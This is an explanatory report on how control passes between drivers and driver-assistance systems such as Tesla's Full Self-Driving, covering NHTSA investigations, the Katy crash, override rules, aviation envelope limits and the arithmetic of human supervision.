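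### Hands-free systems from Ford and General Motors

Ford's BlueCruise and General Motors' Super Cruise also let the driver take her hands off the wheel, but only on motorways and other main roads that the companies have mapped. They don't drive through towns, so she rarely has to judge whether the machine has detected a cyclist or a red light. She still has the same four tasks and still has to look at the road.

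A system restricted to motorways avoids many hazards but can still miss a stopped car. NHTSA has been investigating BlueCruise over two fatal crashes in 2024 that happened while it was on, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tesla faces federal investigation into self-driving feature* (2026).

### Three ways back to the person

A driver can switch off a supervised system whenever she likes, for instance to take a different road. When something has gone wrong, control returns to her in one of three ways, which differ mainly in how much notice she gets.

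| How control returns | Who or what detects the problem | Notice the person gets | If she does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprompted takeover | The person | None | The car continues with its mistake |
| Immediate demand | The machine | Whatever time is left, perhaps less than a second | Depends on the design |
| Level 3 request | The machine | Normally at least 10 seconds | The car brings itself to a stop |

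An unprompted takeover follows a silent failure, a machine error that comes with no warning. The software may have missed a stationary queue or mistaken an exit for the main road. The system detects nothing wrong, so it sounds no alarm. A later section covers how reliably people catch such errors and how long they take.

With an immediate demand, the machine detects that it can't continue and alerts the driver to take over at once. A Tesla can do this by showing a red steering wheel on the screen and sounding an alarm. At Level 2, the machine does not have to give the driver a minimum time to respond, since she is supposed to be watching already.

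The usefulness of a takeover demand depends on several delays, and NHTSA asks Tesla to measure each of them for FSD. After something obscures a camera's view, the software takes time to recognise the problem, and more time may pass before the alert and again before the system disengages. Suppose low sun blinds a camera eight seconds before the car would reach a stopped lorry. If the software takes three seconds to recognise the problem and one more to raise the alert, the driver has four seconds to respond. If those two steps take seven and a half seconds, she has half a second, and the demand is hardly better than a silent failure. NHTSA also asks whether the car brakes or steers at or before disengagement, because a car that has started to slow gives her more time.

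### The timed request at Level 3

At Level 3 the person doesn't have to watch the road, so a request to take over has to come early enough for her to look up and work out what is happening. UN Regulation No. 157, the international rule for such systems on motorways, calls this request a transition demand. The car keeps driving after the request, but if she hasn't taken over after about 10 seconds, it slows down in its lane, switches on its hazard lights and stops. It may start doing this sooner if there is a severe fault.

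At 95 km/h on a motorway, a car travels 264 m in ten seconds. The system has to drive that whole distance safely even though it has already detected that something is wrong or that it is about to reach its limits. Stopping in the lane is also dangerous. The risk is small in a traffic jam but considerable when the cars behind are doing 130 km/h.

These demands make Level 3 expensive and restrict where it works. BMW's and Mercedes' systems needed lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances), radar, cameras, powerful computers and weather data, according to S&P Global (2026). Until recently they worked only in good weather, at up to 60 km/h, on approved German motorways. The feature cost buyers €6,000 to €7,000 and regularly switched itself off.

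Both companies have now withdrawn these systems from their newest flagship cars. Mercedes had offered its system, Drive Pilot, since 2021 and had raised its top speed to 95 km/h, but it left the system out of the revised S-Class and offers a supervised one for door-to-door driving instead (electrive, *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving*, 2026). BMW does not offer Level 3 on the revised 7 Series, citing weak demand, but is still developing the technology (Padeanu, *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*, 2026).

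Mercedes' longer-term plan is less clear. Its representatives told WardsAuto that the company was working on a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h). But in November 2026, its technology chief, Jörg Burzer, said Mercedes would skip Level 3 and go straight to Level 4, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language report *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026). He did not expect Level 4 cars to enter mass production until after 2030.

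China has cautiously moved the other way. In December 2025 its industry ministry approved the country's first two Level 3 models, the Arcfox Alpha S and a Deepal from the carmaker Changan. The Arcfox fleet had covered more than 150,000 km by mid-October 2026, according to People's Daily Online's *Chinese smart cars accelerate from test track to commercial competition* (2026). Private buyers can't order either model with Level 3, according to *工信部公布首批L3级自动驾驶车型准入许可，两款车暂不面向个人销售*, a summary by AI透视镜 (2026) on the Chinese portal Sina. Designated companies run the cars on set roads, at up to 50 km/h for the Deepal and 80 km/h for the Arcfox, and members of the public can ride in them as taxi passengers.

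By late 2026, private buyers could buy few or no new cars with Level 3. In Germany, carmakers have replaced a system that worked on a few roads and gave people about ten seconds' notice to take over. The new systems drive on many more roads but do not guarantee any notice. This makes it more important for supervised systems to detect their own limits in time.

### Full Self-Driving in poor visibility

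NHTSA has been investigating whether FSD can do this when its cameras can't see well. Tesla's driver assistance used cameras and radar until mid-2021, when the company began switching to cameras alone. Low sun, fog and dust can degrade a camera's view, while radar works in sun glare and usually in fog. As part of the switch, Tesla developed a degradation detection system, which is meant to detect when the cameras' view has become too poor and alert the driver while she still has time to respond.

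It is hard for a system that uses only cameras to recognise when its view is poor, because it has to judge the view from the same cameras. A hazy picture of an empty road can look much like one in which the haze hides a grey lorry. A second kind of sensor, such as radar, would provide an independent check, since the software could compare its readings with the camera images.

NHTSA opened its investigation, PE24031, into about 2.4 million cars in October 2024 after four reported crashes. By March 2026 the agency had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that FSD had not detected common conditions that impaired its cameras, or had given no alert until immediately before the crash. The agency found more crashes of this kind in Tesla's responses, and in each of them FSD had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

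In those crashes, both the driving software and the system that was supposed to warn about poor visibility failed because of it. Fog and low sun also impair human vision, so both drivers can be at their worst at the same time, and the person may not have seen much better than the software.

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla submitted its report on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. Almost two years later, NHTSA still had no information on when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed at the time.

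On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 cars. NHTSA must take this step before a recall, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* (2026). The agency also added six incidents that might be related, and said the available data raised concerns about the updated system as well as the original.

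Nine crashes among millions of cars show how the system can fail, but not how often it does. NHTSA believes there may be more, because gaps in Tesla's data and labelling prevented the company from identifying every crash in which FSD was on. There is also no public count of the times the system warned a driver early enough and no crash followed. The agency has since asked Tesla how far its cars travel each month in each driving mode, which it would need to know to calculate a crash rate.

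The July 2026 letter suggests that NHTSA is examining the driver's side of the handback as closely as the cameras. NHTSA writes that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD had reached its limits, or that they were responsible for avoiding the hazard. It also asks about Tesla's 2024 change to the "FSD Degraded" alert, which turned the alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. A driver who is watching the road, as supervision requires, can easily miss a silent yellow message. Tesla may have had a reason for the change, such as too many false alarms, and NHTSA asks for the studies behind it.

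A more sensitive detector would catch more dangerous glare but also give more false alarms, which people learn to ignore. NHTSA therefore asks how often the detector was right and wrong, both when there was dangerous glare and when there wasn't, and whether Tesla's efforts to reduce needless braking caused the detector to miss more real cases.

Tesla has said that a newer technique, direct photon counting, eliminates the loss of vision that glare causes. NHTSA asks which cars have it and whether it would have helped in the nine crashes. It also requests all material related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) argues that this request directs the investigation at Tesla's decision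 to remove radar. The document is not public, and its title alone is weak evidence of what Tesla's engineers had concluded.

NHTSA lists several public statements about these same conditions. Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". When another user posted that the system struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Musk replied that it "can operate in all conditions". A driver who had read this would have less reason to take over in fog.

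NHTSA is running a separate investigation, PE25012, into whether FSD breaks traffic laws, for example at traffic signals. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) sets out the investigation's scope.

Tesla's answers to NHTSA's questions about poor visibility were due on 12 August 2026. The company asked for six more weeks on eight of the questions, including those about "Radar Saves Us", the alerts and the crashes. NHTSA agreed to a new deadline of 23 September (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). By early December, the agency had announced neither a recall nor the end of the investigation.

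## Whose command takes effect when driver and machine disagree

The person behind the wheel can overrule FSD with the steering wheel, brake or accelerator, but each override works differently. Pressing the brake slows the car and switches the system off, while pressing the accelerator speeds the car up and leaves the system on.

### What each control does to a supervised system

The *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* chapter of Tesla's Model S manual doesn't list the accelerator among the controls that switch FSD off. Tesla recommends using the pedal in some situations, for example pressing it lightly when FSD is slow to move off from a stop sign.

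Treating the pedals differently makes sense because a driver who brakes usually thinks something is wrong, while one who accelerates a little may only be impatient. If every touch of the accelerator switched the system off, the driver could lose automatic steering halfway across a junction.

The international rule for Level 2 systems, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), defines driver override as any action by which the driver temporarily intervenes through the brakes, transmission, accelerator or steering. It also requires that the system not limit the driver's ability to intervene at any time. Overriding a system is therefore different from switching it off, since a driver can override the speed it sets while it stays on and possibly continues to steer.

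Steering can also leave part of the system running. In an earlier edition of the manual, Tesla told Cybertruck owners that cruise control remains active after they disengage FSD by steering. If a driver of such a car swerves around a fallen branch, she takes over the steering, but cruise control still regulates the speed. Of the three controls, only the brake reliably returns both steering and speed to her.

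### Cancelling emergency braking and lane correction

Drivers can cancel automatic emergency braking in many cars, including Tesla's. According to the *Collision Avoidance Assist* chapter of Tesla's manual, the system stops braking if the driver turns the wheel sharply, accelerates hard, or presses and releases the brake pedal. Tesla gives the same rules for the Model 3.

These actions are meant to show that the driver is awake and has a plan of her own, but they don't always. A frightened driver may stab at the brake and let go, which, according to Tesla's wording, would cancel the braking she needs.

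The driver has very little time to cancel automatic emergency braking. A car braking at 8 m/s² from 50 km/h stops in 1.7 seconds. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to understand what is happening can cancel the braking only in the last 0.2 seconds, so in practice the system's command takes effect, even if the manual lets the driver override it.

Lane correction is easier to overrule. International steering rules require that a driver be able to deliberately override steering assistance, and they cap the force needed at 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a 5 kg bag. In most cars on sale, the woman who steered towards a motorcycle in her blind spot could have overridden the correction and hit it.

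Anti-lock brakes give her no such option, since no movement of her foot will stop them from releasing the pressure.

In September 2026 Tesla announced Automatic Collision Evasion, which can switch FSD on while the person is driving if a crash is imminent and braking may not be enough. Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving can now take over manual driving* adds that it may also engage when the driver is heavily distracted or has switched FSD off by accident. According to Gear Live's *Tesla’s FSD Can Now Take the Wheel While You’re the One Driving* (2026), which relays details from the website Not a Tesla App, the driver can cancel the manoeuvre only by steering forcefully. Braking slows the car further but doesn't cancel the manoeuvre, and the accelerator has no effect.

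This is close to what Toyota demonstrated with Guardian, except that Guardian was supposed to return control after the correction. Tesla's feature continues to drive, so the primary driver becomes the supervisor of a system she didn't switch on.

| What the person does | FSD is driving | Emergency braking is under way | Automatic Collision Evasion is under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes | FSD switches off | Pressing and releasing cancels it | Car slows more, manoeuvre continues |
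| Steers | FSD switches off | A sharp turn cancels it | Cancels it, if she uses enough force |
| Accelerates | Car speeds up, FSD stays on | A hard press cancels it | No effect |

### Three layers in one car

In a Tesla on FSD, the software drives, the person corrects it, and automatic emergency braking can slow or stop the car if both miss a hazard.

Suppose FSD fails to detect that the car ahead has stopped while the person is looking at a road sign. The emergency braking system overrides FSD and brakes. This also disengages FSD, so the person has to drive once the braking ends. If she had pressed the accelerator hard during the braking, she would have overridden the emergency system.

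The person therefore acts last in that sequence, as the SAE description of Level 2 implies. This holds for the system that drives, but only partly for the car as a whole. She can't lock the wheels or accelerate through an evasive manoeuvre, and at very low speed the car may prevent her from accelerating into an obstacle.

The emergency layer adds a third source of mistakes, because it can be wrong when the other two are right. *NHTSA ODI #11705810* (vindecoder.site, 2025) reproduces a complaint to NHTSA from the owner of a new Model Y, who reported that emergency braking stopped the car abruptly on a residential street at night with FSD on. The owner said they saw nothing ahead and reported no collision, but described a whiplash effect on the people inside. This is one unverified account.

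### The crash in Katy, Texas

On 19 June 2026 a Tesla running FSD crashed into a house in Katy, near Houston, and killed a woman inside. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its first findings that July in *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026).

At about 8:03 p.m., a 44-year-old man was alone in a 2025 Model 3 travelling east on Rose Hollow Lane, a two-lane residential street with a speed limit of 30 mph (48 km/h). The street ends at Blooming Park Lane, where eastbound drivers must turn right. The weather was clear, the road was dry and it was still daylight.

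The driver had engaged FSD, but data from the car indicate that he then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100 percent. The car went straight on at the junction, left the road, crossed part of a driveway and hit the house at more than 70 mph (113 km/h). Covering Katy News reports that Martha Avila, 76, died at the scene. The driver had minor injuries.

Tesla had given a similar account within days. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its AI work, wrote on X that the car reached 73 mph and that the driver "had the accelerator pressed even after the crash", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* reports that the driver told police he had passed out while using the system, and that investigators found searches on his phone including "Tesla FSD too timid". Prosecutors charged him with manslaughter on 1 July.

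The NTSB has not determined the probable cause. In its preliminary report, the agency doesn't explain why the driver pressed the pedal or say for how long, whether he was conscious, or whether FSD was still steering. It wrote that he "overrode" the system, but a Tesla driver can do that without turning the system off, so it may have been on until the impact.

The report also doesn't mention emergency braking. According to Tesla's manual, the system reacts to vehicles, motorcycles, bicycles and pedestrians, so it may not have recognised a brick wall. If it did, a hard press of the accelerator could have cancelled the braking. An older Model 3 manual defined hard acceleration as the pedal moving from below 90 percent to above 90 percent while the car was braking. A pedal already on the floor wouldn't meet that definition, so it isn't clear what the car should have done.

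Some news coverage went further than the investigators. The Next Web wrote that the finding clears the software in this crash, and Condon (2026) wrote in *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother's living room* that it suggests the software was not to blame. The data make it very unlikely that FSD set the car's speed at 70 mph, but they don't show that the car's other systems did all they could, or that a car should carry out such a command.

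### Does the crash undermine human final authority?

People usually argue that the driver should have final authority because she understands the situation better than the machine does and is responsible for the result. Both reasons assume that she presses the pedal deliberately.

There are at least three explanations for what happened in Katy. The driver may have wanted to go fast, perhaps because he found FSD too slow. He may have meant to brake and pressed the wrong pedal. Or he may have passed out, as he told police, with his foot on the accelerator. In the second case the car did the opposite of what he wanted, and in the third he wasn't deciding anything.

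The phone searches fit the first explanation, but they don't establish what he was doing at that moment. A pedal that stays down after the crash fits the other two at least as well, though a driver thrown about by an impact at that speed may have no control over his foot.

Refusing the command would have been better for everyone under any of the three. A car turning right on a 10 m radius, with a brisk sideways acceleration of 4 m/s², can travel at about 14 mph. At 70 mph, it needs 61 m to stop even under full braking. Software that could detect the end of the road had grounds to treat the car as leaving its safety envelope long before it got to the house.

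A late response would have helped too. Two seconds of full braking slows a car from 70 mph to about 34 mph, which removes more than three quarters of the impact energy. That might not have saved Martha Avila, but she would have had a much better chance.

It is harder to write a rule that works on other streets. Drivers sometimes have good reason to floor the accelerator, such as to clear a level crossing or avoid being hit from the side. If the car refused every full press above the speed limit, it would block them when they needed to accelerate. Refusing only when the car was about to leave the road would have covered Katy without affecting those drivers. But the software would have to recognise where the road ends, and the low sun and fog crashes show that cameras can fail to detect things much larger than a kerb.

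Tesla has two features that can override the accelerator, but neither was built for a street like this one. Obstacle-Aware Acceleration, which cuts motor power when something is directly in front of the car, works only below 10 mph. Automatic Collision Evasion came out after the crash, and Notebookcheck's *It may soon be impossible to crash in a Tesla* reports that it works only on divided highways, below 85 mph and with no pedestrians or cyclists nearby.

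### When the machine overrules a driver who is right

The same pedal has protected many drivers when their cars braked unexpectedly. In February 2022 NHTSA began investigating "phantom braking" in about 695,000 Teslas. It closed the case in June 2026 with *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026). By then the agency and Tesla had about 25,900 reports of cars slowing for no visible reason while cruise control, Autopilot or FSD was on.

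The car typically lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds while travelling at motorway speed, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator, which overrode the deceleration. NHTSA identified no collisions. Reports had also fallen, from 45 in 2024 to three in the first half of 2026. The agency considered the demonstrated hazard low, but noted that closing the case doesn't mean there is no defect.

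Ordinary following distances explain why so many false alarms did so little damage. If a car loses 20 mph and the driver behind brakes in the same way a second and a half later, the gap between them shrinks by about 13 m. A two-second gap at 110 km/h is 61 m, so an ordinary follower is safe, but one 10 m behind will hit the car. The driver in front protects a tailgater by pressing the accelerator early, which shortens the slowdown.

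A rule that prevented drivers from overriding the machine's braking with the accelerator would have left thousands of them unable to stop phantom braking. Giving the accelerator priority made phantom braking survivable, but it also let a car reach 70 mph on Rose Hollow Lane.

Phantom braking came from the systems that drive the car, and NHTSA distinguished it from automatic emergency braking. Emergency systems can also brake when there is no need. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024) investigated one such problem, which had 69 reports. Emergency systems also brake harder, so each false activation is more dangerous to the people behind.

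Swerving for no reason is more dangerous than braking for no reason, because the car enters somebody else's space instead of staying in its lane, where following drivers expect it to be. Electrek raises this worry about Automatic Collision Evasion and says it has documented the same generation of software swerving towards a ditch for no reason. Restricting the feature to divided roads removes oncoming traffic, which is the most dangerous thing to swerve into. Tesla has not published how often the feature acts wrongly, so nobody outside the company can judge whether it prevents more crashes than it causes.

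### Hard and soft limits in aircraft

Toyota borrowed the idea of a safety envelope from aviation, where aircraft makers have disagreed for decades about who should have final authority at the envelope's edge.

Airbus uses hard limits. In normal operation, an A320 will not bank beyond 67 degrees or pull more than 2.5 times the force of gravity, whatever the pilot does with the stick. A pilot who has to avoid a mountain can therefore pull the stick all the way back without worrying about breaking the wings.

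Boeing prefers soft limits. On the 777, the controls get heavier as the aircraft approaches a limit, but the pilot can exceed it by pushing harder. People who favour this approach often cite a China Airlines 747 that fell into a dive over the Pacific in 1985. The crew pulled out at about five times the force of gravity, bending the aircraft, and then landed it. A hard limit of 2.5 times gravity might have prevented that recovery, although an aircraft with hard limits might never have entered the dive.

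Cars already have both hard limits, such as anti-lock braking, and soft ones, such as lane correction and speed limiters that the driver can override by pushing the accelerator past a click at the end of its travel.

A hard limit depends on accurate sensor data. In 2008 a Qantas A330 received false readings of its angle to the oncoming air and twice pitched nose-down in cruise, injuring more than 100 people. The captain pulled back on the stick, but at first the aircraft seemed not to respond. Airbus designs its aircraft to drop some of their limits when the computers detect that the sensors disagree, but here the software failed to reject the bad data.

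The Boeing 737 MAX had a worse version of the problem. Its automatic system, MCAS, acted against the pilots by pushing the nose down when it calculated that the aircraft was close to a stall. MCAS relied on a single sensor, whose failures led to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column stopped the automatic system from trimming the nose down. MCAS bypassed that cut-out, so the pilots' most natural reaction no longer stopped the nose-down trim. They could still interrupt MCAS with the trim switches on the column, but it started again seconds later. A separate pair of switches would disable it, though Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing's redesign compares readings from two sensors, lets MCAS act only once per event and ensures that the pilots can always overcome it with the column.

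The best argument for letting a machine overrule a pilot comes from fighter jets. Since 2014, American F-16s have carried an automatic ground collision avoidance system, which compares the aircraft's path with a stored map of the terrain. The system takes control at the last moment when a hard pull-up would still clear the ground, rolls the wings level, climbs, and then returns control to the pilot. It has saved more than a dozen pilots, several of whom had passed out from the force of a turn.

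Its engineers decided that the system must first do no harm, then not impede the pilot, and only then avoid the ground. It also has an easier job than a car does, because terrain doesn't move the way traffic does.

An F-16 pilot can override the aircraft's automated system with a paddle switch on the stick. An unconscious pilot is very unlikely to hold down that switch, so the system can treat holding it as a deliberate decision to override. It can't safely assume the same when a driver presses a car's accelerator, because people do that during ordinary driving and sometimes by mistake. However, a separate switch is useful only to people who know about it, as the 737 MAX showed, and car drivers get far less training than pilots.

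### Systems that refuse the wrong pedal

Pedal-error systems are the clearest case of regulators deciding that a car should override its driver. They are meant for drivers who press the accelerator when they mean to brake. UN News' *Road safety gets a boost with new UN fix for ‘pedal error’* reports that older drivers in Japan are eight times more likely to do this than other generations.

The common standard is UN Regulation No. 175 on "acceleration control for pedal error", which entered into force on 23 June 2025. The United Nations lists 59 parties to it. The regulation sets the requirements for approving a system, and each country decides whether to make such systems compulsory. Japan will require them on new automatic cars from September 2028, and on imported ones a year later. In the Japanese test, a stationary car faces an obstacle 1 m or 1.5 m ahead while someone presses the accelerator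 to the floor.

According to EVKX's *Pedal Misapplication Prevention*, the controller evaluates the pedal position together with the car's speed, selected gear, steering angle and distance to the obstacle. If the combination looks dangerous, the system may warn the driver, cut the motor's power, apply the brakes or hold the car still afterwards.

Test methods cover the same narrow conditions. In a standard distributed by BSI, the British standards body, the car accelerates from a standstill in a straight line towards another car. A draft from ISO, the international standards organisation, covers a car creeping towards a pedestrian.

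Tesla's Obstacle-Aware Acceleration works similarly, but Tesla promises only a softer impact. In its example, a driver presses hard on the accelerator in front of a closed garage door, and the car still hits the door but does less damage.

According to Teslarati, Elluswamy claimed in 2022 that Tesla's software prevented about 40 crashes a day in which drivers floored the accelerator by mistake. Tesla has not shown how it counted them. Still, Tesla boasted in 2022 that its cars ignored a fully pressed accelerator, and in 2026 it told the public that a driver had overridden its software by pressing the pedal all the way.

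The low speed limit makes sense if we count the system's mistakes as well as the drivers'. Suppose that drivers of those cars also floored the accelerator for good reasons a million times a day, and that the system wrongly refused one press in 10,000. It would obstruct 100 drivers a day to prevent 40 crashes. That is well worth it in a car park, where a wrongful refusal is a brief annoyance, but on a slip road with a lorry coming up behind, a refusal could kill someone.

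The conditions may widen. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 175* lists papers from a group drafting a global version of the rule, including plans for a driving-simulator experiment and an analysis of Korean crashes. A global version could also take effect in the United States, which doesn't apply UN regulations like the current one.

### When each side should have the last word

Giving the machine final authority is easiest to defend when the driver's command has almost no sensible explanation and refusing it would do little harm. A full press of the accelerator a metre from a wall meets both conditions. Anti-lock braking does too, since a driver hardly ever wants locked wheels. When the machine takes more forceful action at higher speed, its makers should have to show how often it acts wrongly, check one sensor against another and let the driver stop it by instinct. Drivers can stop Tesla's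 evasion feature this way, since they naturally fight a wheel that moves by itself, but the company has published no error rate.

The driver should have final authority when she is awake, has time to act and knows something the machine may have missed. This covers most of what a supervisor does, including accelerating when the car slows for a hazard that isn't there. But the car need not obey every press of a pedal. It could require a driver to confirm that she wants full power, for instance by lifting her foot and pressing again when the car warns that it is about to leave the road. Someone who had passed out couldn't do that, and someone pressing the wrong pedal would have a chance to notice. The rule would need testing, because a second's delay could hurt a driver who is escaping a collision, but it would respect her decisions better than treating the pressure of her foot as a command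 even when she is unconscious.

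## How often the second driver catches the first driver's mistakes

Final authority helps a driver only if she notices in time that something is wrong. Likewise, a machine backing up a human driver can't correct an error it doesn't detect, and it can do harm by overriding a driver who was right.

### The crash-rate formula

The safety of a car with two drivers comes down to one formula:

crash rate = e × m + w

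Here, e is how often the primary driver makes a dangerous error, meaning one that will end in a crash unless somebody corrects it, and m is the share of those errors that the secondary driver misses or catches too late. The last term, w, is the rate of crashes that the secondary driver causes.

Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, used the product e × m to analyse self-driving prototypes tested on public roads with a human supervisor on board. They added that a similar approach could work for production cars that do much of the driving themselves.

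Suppose, for illustration, that a machine makes a dangerous error every 1,000 miles and its supervisor misses 1 percent of these errors. In 100,000 miles the machine makes 100 errors, the supervisor catches 99, and the car crashes once. Now suppose a better machine makes an error only every 10,000 miles, but its supervisor misses 10 percent. In 100,000 miles it makes ten errors, the supervisor catches nine, and the car again crashes once. The second machine makes a tenth as many errors, but the car is no safer. If its supervisor missed 20 percent, the car would crash twice as often as the one with the worse machine.

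These examples leave out w, the crashes a supervisor causes by braking hard or grabbing the wheel when the machine was right.

With an emergency override system, w matters much more. Suppose a person makes five dangerous errors per million miles and the guard misses 40 percent of them, leaving two crashes per million miles. If one in every 100 needless interventions causes a crash, the total then depends heavily on how often the guard intervenes when it shouldn't.

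| How often the guard intervenes needlessly | Crashes it fails to prevent, per million miles | Crashes it causes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard in the car | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Every 50,000 miles | 2 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| Every 5,000 miles | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Every 1,000 miles | 2 | 10 | 12 |

If the guard intervenes needlessly more than about once every 3,300 miles, the driver is safer without it, even though it catches 60 percent of her dangerous errors.

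Even the best guard in the table intervenes needlessly about seven times for each crash it prevents. Dangerous errors are so rare that false alarms outnumber them even when the false alarm rate is very low. A driver could own the car for years and experience only one intervention, which would probably be needless, and reasonably conclude that the system doesn't work.

### When both drivers miss the same hazard

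The formula is exact if m describes the errors that the primary driver actually makes. In practice, researchers measure how often people miss hazards under other conditions, such as on a test track in good weather, and multiply that share by the machine's error rate. This assumes independence, meaning that the secondary driver is no worse than usual when the primary driver errs.

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, argues that even a mediocre second checker is valuable as long as the two checkers make different mistakes. In its example, a researcher spots 80 percent of hazards and an AI assistant spots 70 percent. If their misses are unrelated, both miss only 6 percent of hazards (20 percent of 30 percent). But if the assistant also misses every hazard that the researcher misses, both miss 20 percent and the assistant has added nothing.

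Glare and fog make it harder for both the machine and the person to see, so their errors are not independent. Suppose 5 percent of a car's miles are in bad glare, and every error the person misses causes a crash. In clear conditions, the machine makes an error every 10,000 miles and the person misses 1 percent of them. In glare, the machine makes errors ten times as often and the person misses 20 percent. Multiplying the average error rate by the average share missed gives about 3 crashes per million miles. Calculating each condition separately and adding the results gives about 11, more than 90 percent of them in glare.

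The crashes that prompted NHTSA's investigation of Full Self-Driving in poor visibility are of this type, so tests on clear days would provide little information about them.

A guard's mistakes are probably less closely tied to the driver's. Alcohol, tiredness and phones cause many human errors and have no effect on a radar. Fog can still cause both the driver and the guard to make mistakes, especially if the guard relies on cameras.

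### Why people miss more as the machine improves

"Ironies of Automation" (Bainbridge, 1983) described the supervisor's problem in automated industrial plants, long before cars could steer themselves. Bainbridge wrote that designers who try to eliminate the operator still leave the operator with whatever tasks the designers don't know how to automate. These tasks can be an arbitrary collection, with little thought given to how a person is supposed to do them.

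*The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates her first irony, that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the operator's contribution becomes. The operator needs skill to know what to look for and to take over effectively, but automation removes most of the practice that builds this skill. After five years of supervising a car and hardly steering it, a driver may have to make their most difficult manoeuvre yet.

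Attention fades much faster than skill. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a source of information for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. The passage is reproduced in *Ironies of automation* (2020), a blog post about Bainbridge's paper.

Wartime radar operators became worse at noticing enemy movements as their shifts wore on, even when they kept looking at the screen. In a classic 1948 experiment on this problem, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock whose single hand ticked once a second and occasionally jumped two seconds at once. The longer they watched, the more jumps they missed. In *TRI CEO Dr. Gill Pratt presents at the 2017 CES* (Toyota Research Institute, 2017), Pratt had his trade show audience try the test for 20 seconds, clapping at each jump, and joked that about half the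 class had managed it.

A road is more interesting than Mackworth's clock, so the comparison is imperfect, but very little of what happens on the road requires the supervisor to do anything. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Greenlee and others that is closer to the real task. People pressed a button when they noticed a hazard during a 40-minute simulated drive. Overall they did about as well with Level 2 automation as when driving themselves, but their performance fell more steeply with the automation on, and they became worse at telling hazards from harmless events.

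Pratt suggested that a mild second task might help. Long-haul truck drivers have comparatively good safety records, perhaps because they chat on two-way radios and look out for speed traps. He acknowledged that experts disagreed. Truck drivers are professionals who steer for themselves, so their records are weak evidence about people supervising a machine.

#### Over-trust

A supervisor can also stop watching because she thinks she no longer needs to. In the same speech, Pratt said his institute worried that over-trust could build up over many miles without a handback, and that it might, paradoxically, get worse as handbacks became rarer. He offered this as a concern rather than a measured result, but simple arithmetic supports it.

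A person who drives 10,000 miles a year sees about ten dangerous errors a year if the machine errs every 1,000 miles, and about one if it errs every 10,000 miles. At the lower rate, she has a 37 percent chance of seeing no errors in a year. After such a year, she has little basis for telling this machine from one that errs once a century. Each time she looked away and nothing happened also reinforced the habit of looking away.

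*A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* draws on interviews with Tesla users. One of them would forget to nudge the wheel while listening to music or talking on the phone, until the car beeped and switched the system off. Warnings like this can make a driver look back at the road, but they don't necessarily change her belief that the car will cope.

#### Losing track of the situation

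A supervising driver who looks up in time may still not know what is around her. In the plants Bainbridge studied, operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but a supervising driver may have only two seconds. If she has been daydreaming, she has to check the next lane before she can swerve, while someone who had been driving would already know that a van had been there for the last minute. Pratt said that considerable research shows people take longer to reorient themselves the longer they have been disengaged.

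#### The dangerous middle

The combined effect could look like this, again with illustrative numbers:

| The machine errs every | The person misses | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 100 miles | 0.1% | 10 |
| 1,000 miles | 1% | 10 |
| 10,000 miles | 20% | 20 |
| 100,000 miles | 60% | 6 |
| 1,000,000 miles | 90% | 0.9 |

At the top of the table, the machine is so bad that nobody stops watching it. At the bottom, supervision hardly matters, because the car would crash only once per million miles without it. The worst row is in the middle, where the machine is good enough that the person's attention drifts, but she still has to correct it regularly. In the fourth row, the pair still crashes slightly more often than the unaided driver in the earlier example, who crashed five times per million miles.

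Koopman and Osyk argued that a supervisor's ability varies nonlinearly with the machine's failure rate, so assuring safety can become harder as the machine matures. The real curve could be flatter than this one or peak elsewhere. But a carmaker that improves its software can't assume the car has become safer by the same proportion, and it has the most reason to strengthen supervision when customers start to feel they don't need it.

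### The Mountain View crash

On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X on Autopilot steered out of its lane on a motorway in Mountain View, California, and into the triangular area before a left-hand exit. It sped up and hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph, killing the driver. A cushion in front of the barrier would normally have absorbed part of the impact, but an earlier crash had flattened it and the state had not yet repaired it.

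The NTSB concluded that Autopilot steered the car off course because of the system's limitations. It also concluded that the driver did not respond because he was probably distracted by a game on his phone and relied too much on Autopilot. The car detected no hands on the wheel in the last six seconds before the crash, as it travelled about 170 m, and neither he nor the car braked.

His family said he had complained that Autopilot had steered towards the same barrier before, and he had evidently caught the error on those occasions. A supervisor who knows about a specific fault can still miss it later, so better instructions alone seem unlikely to solve the problem.

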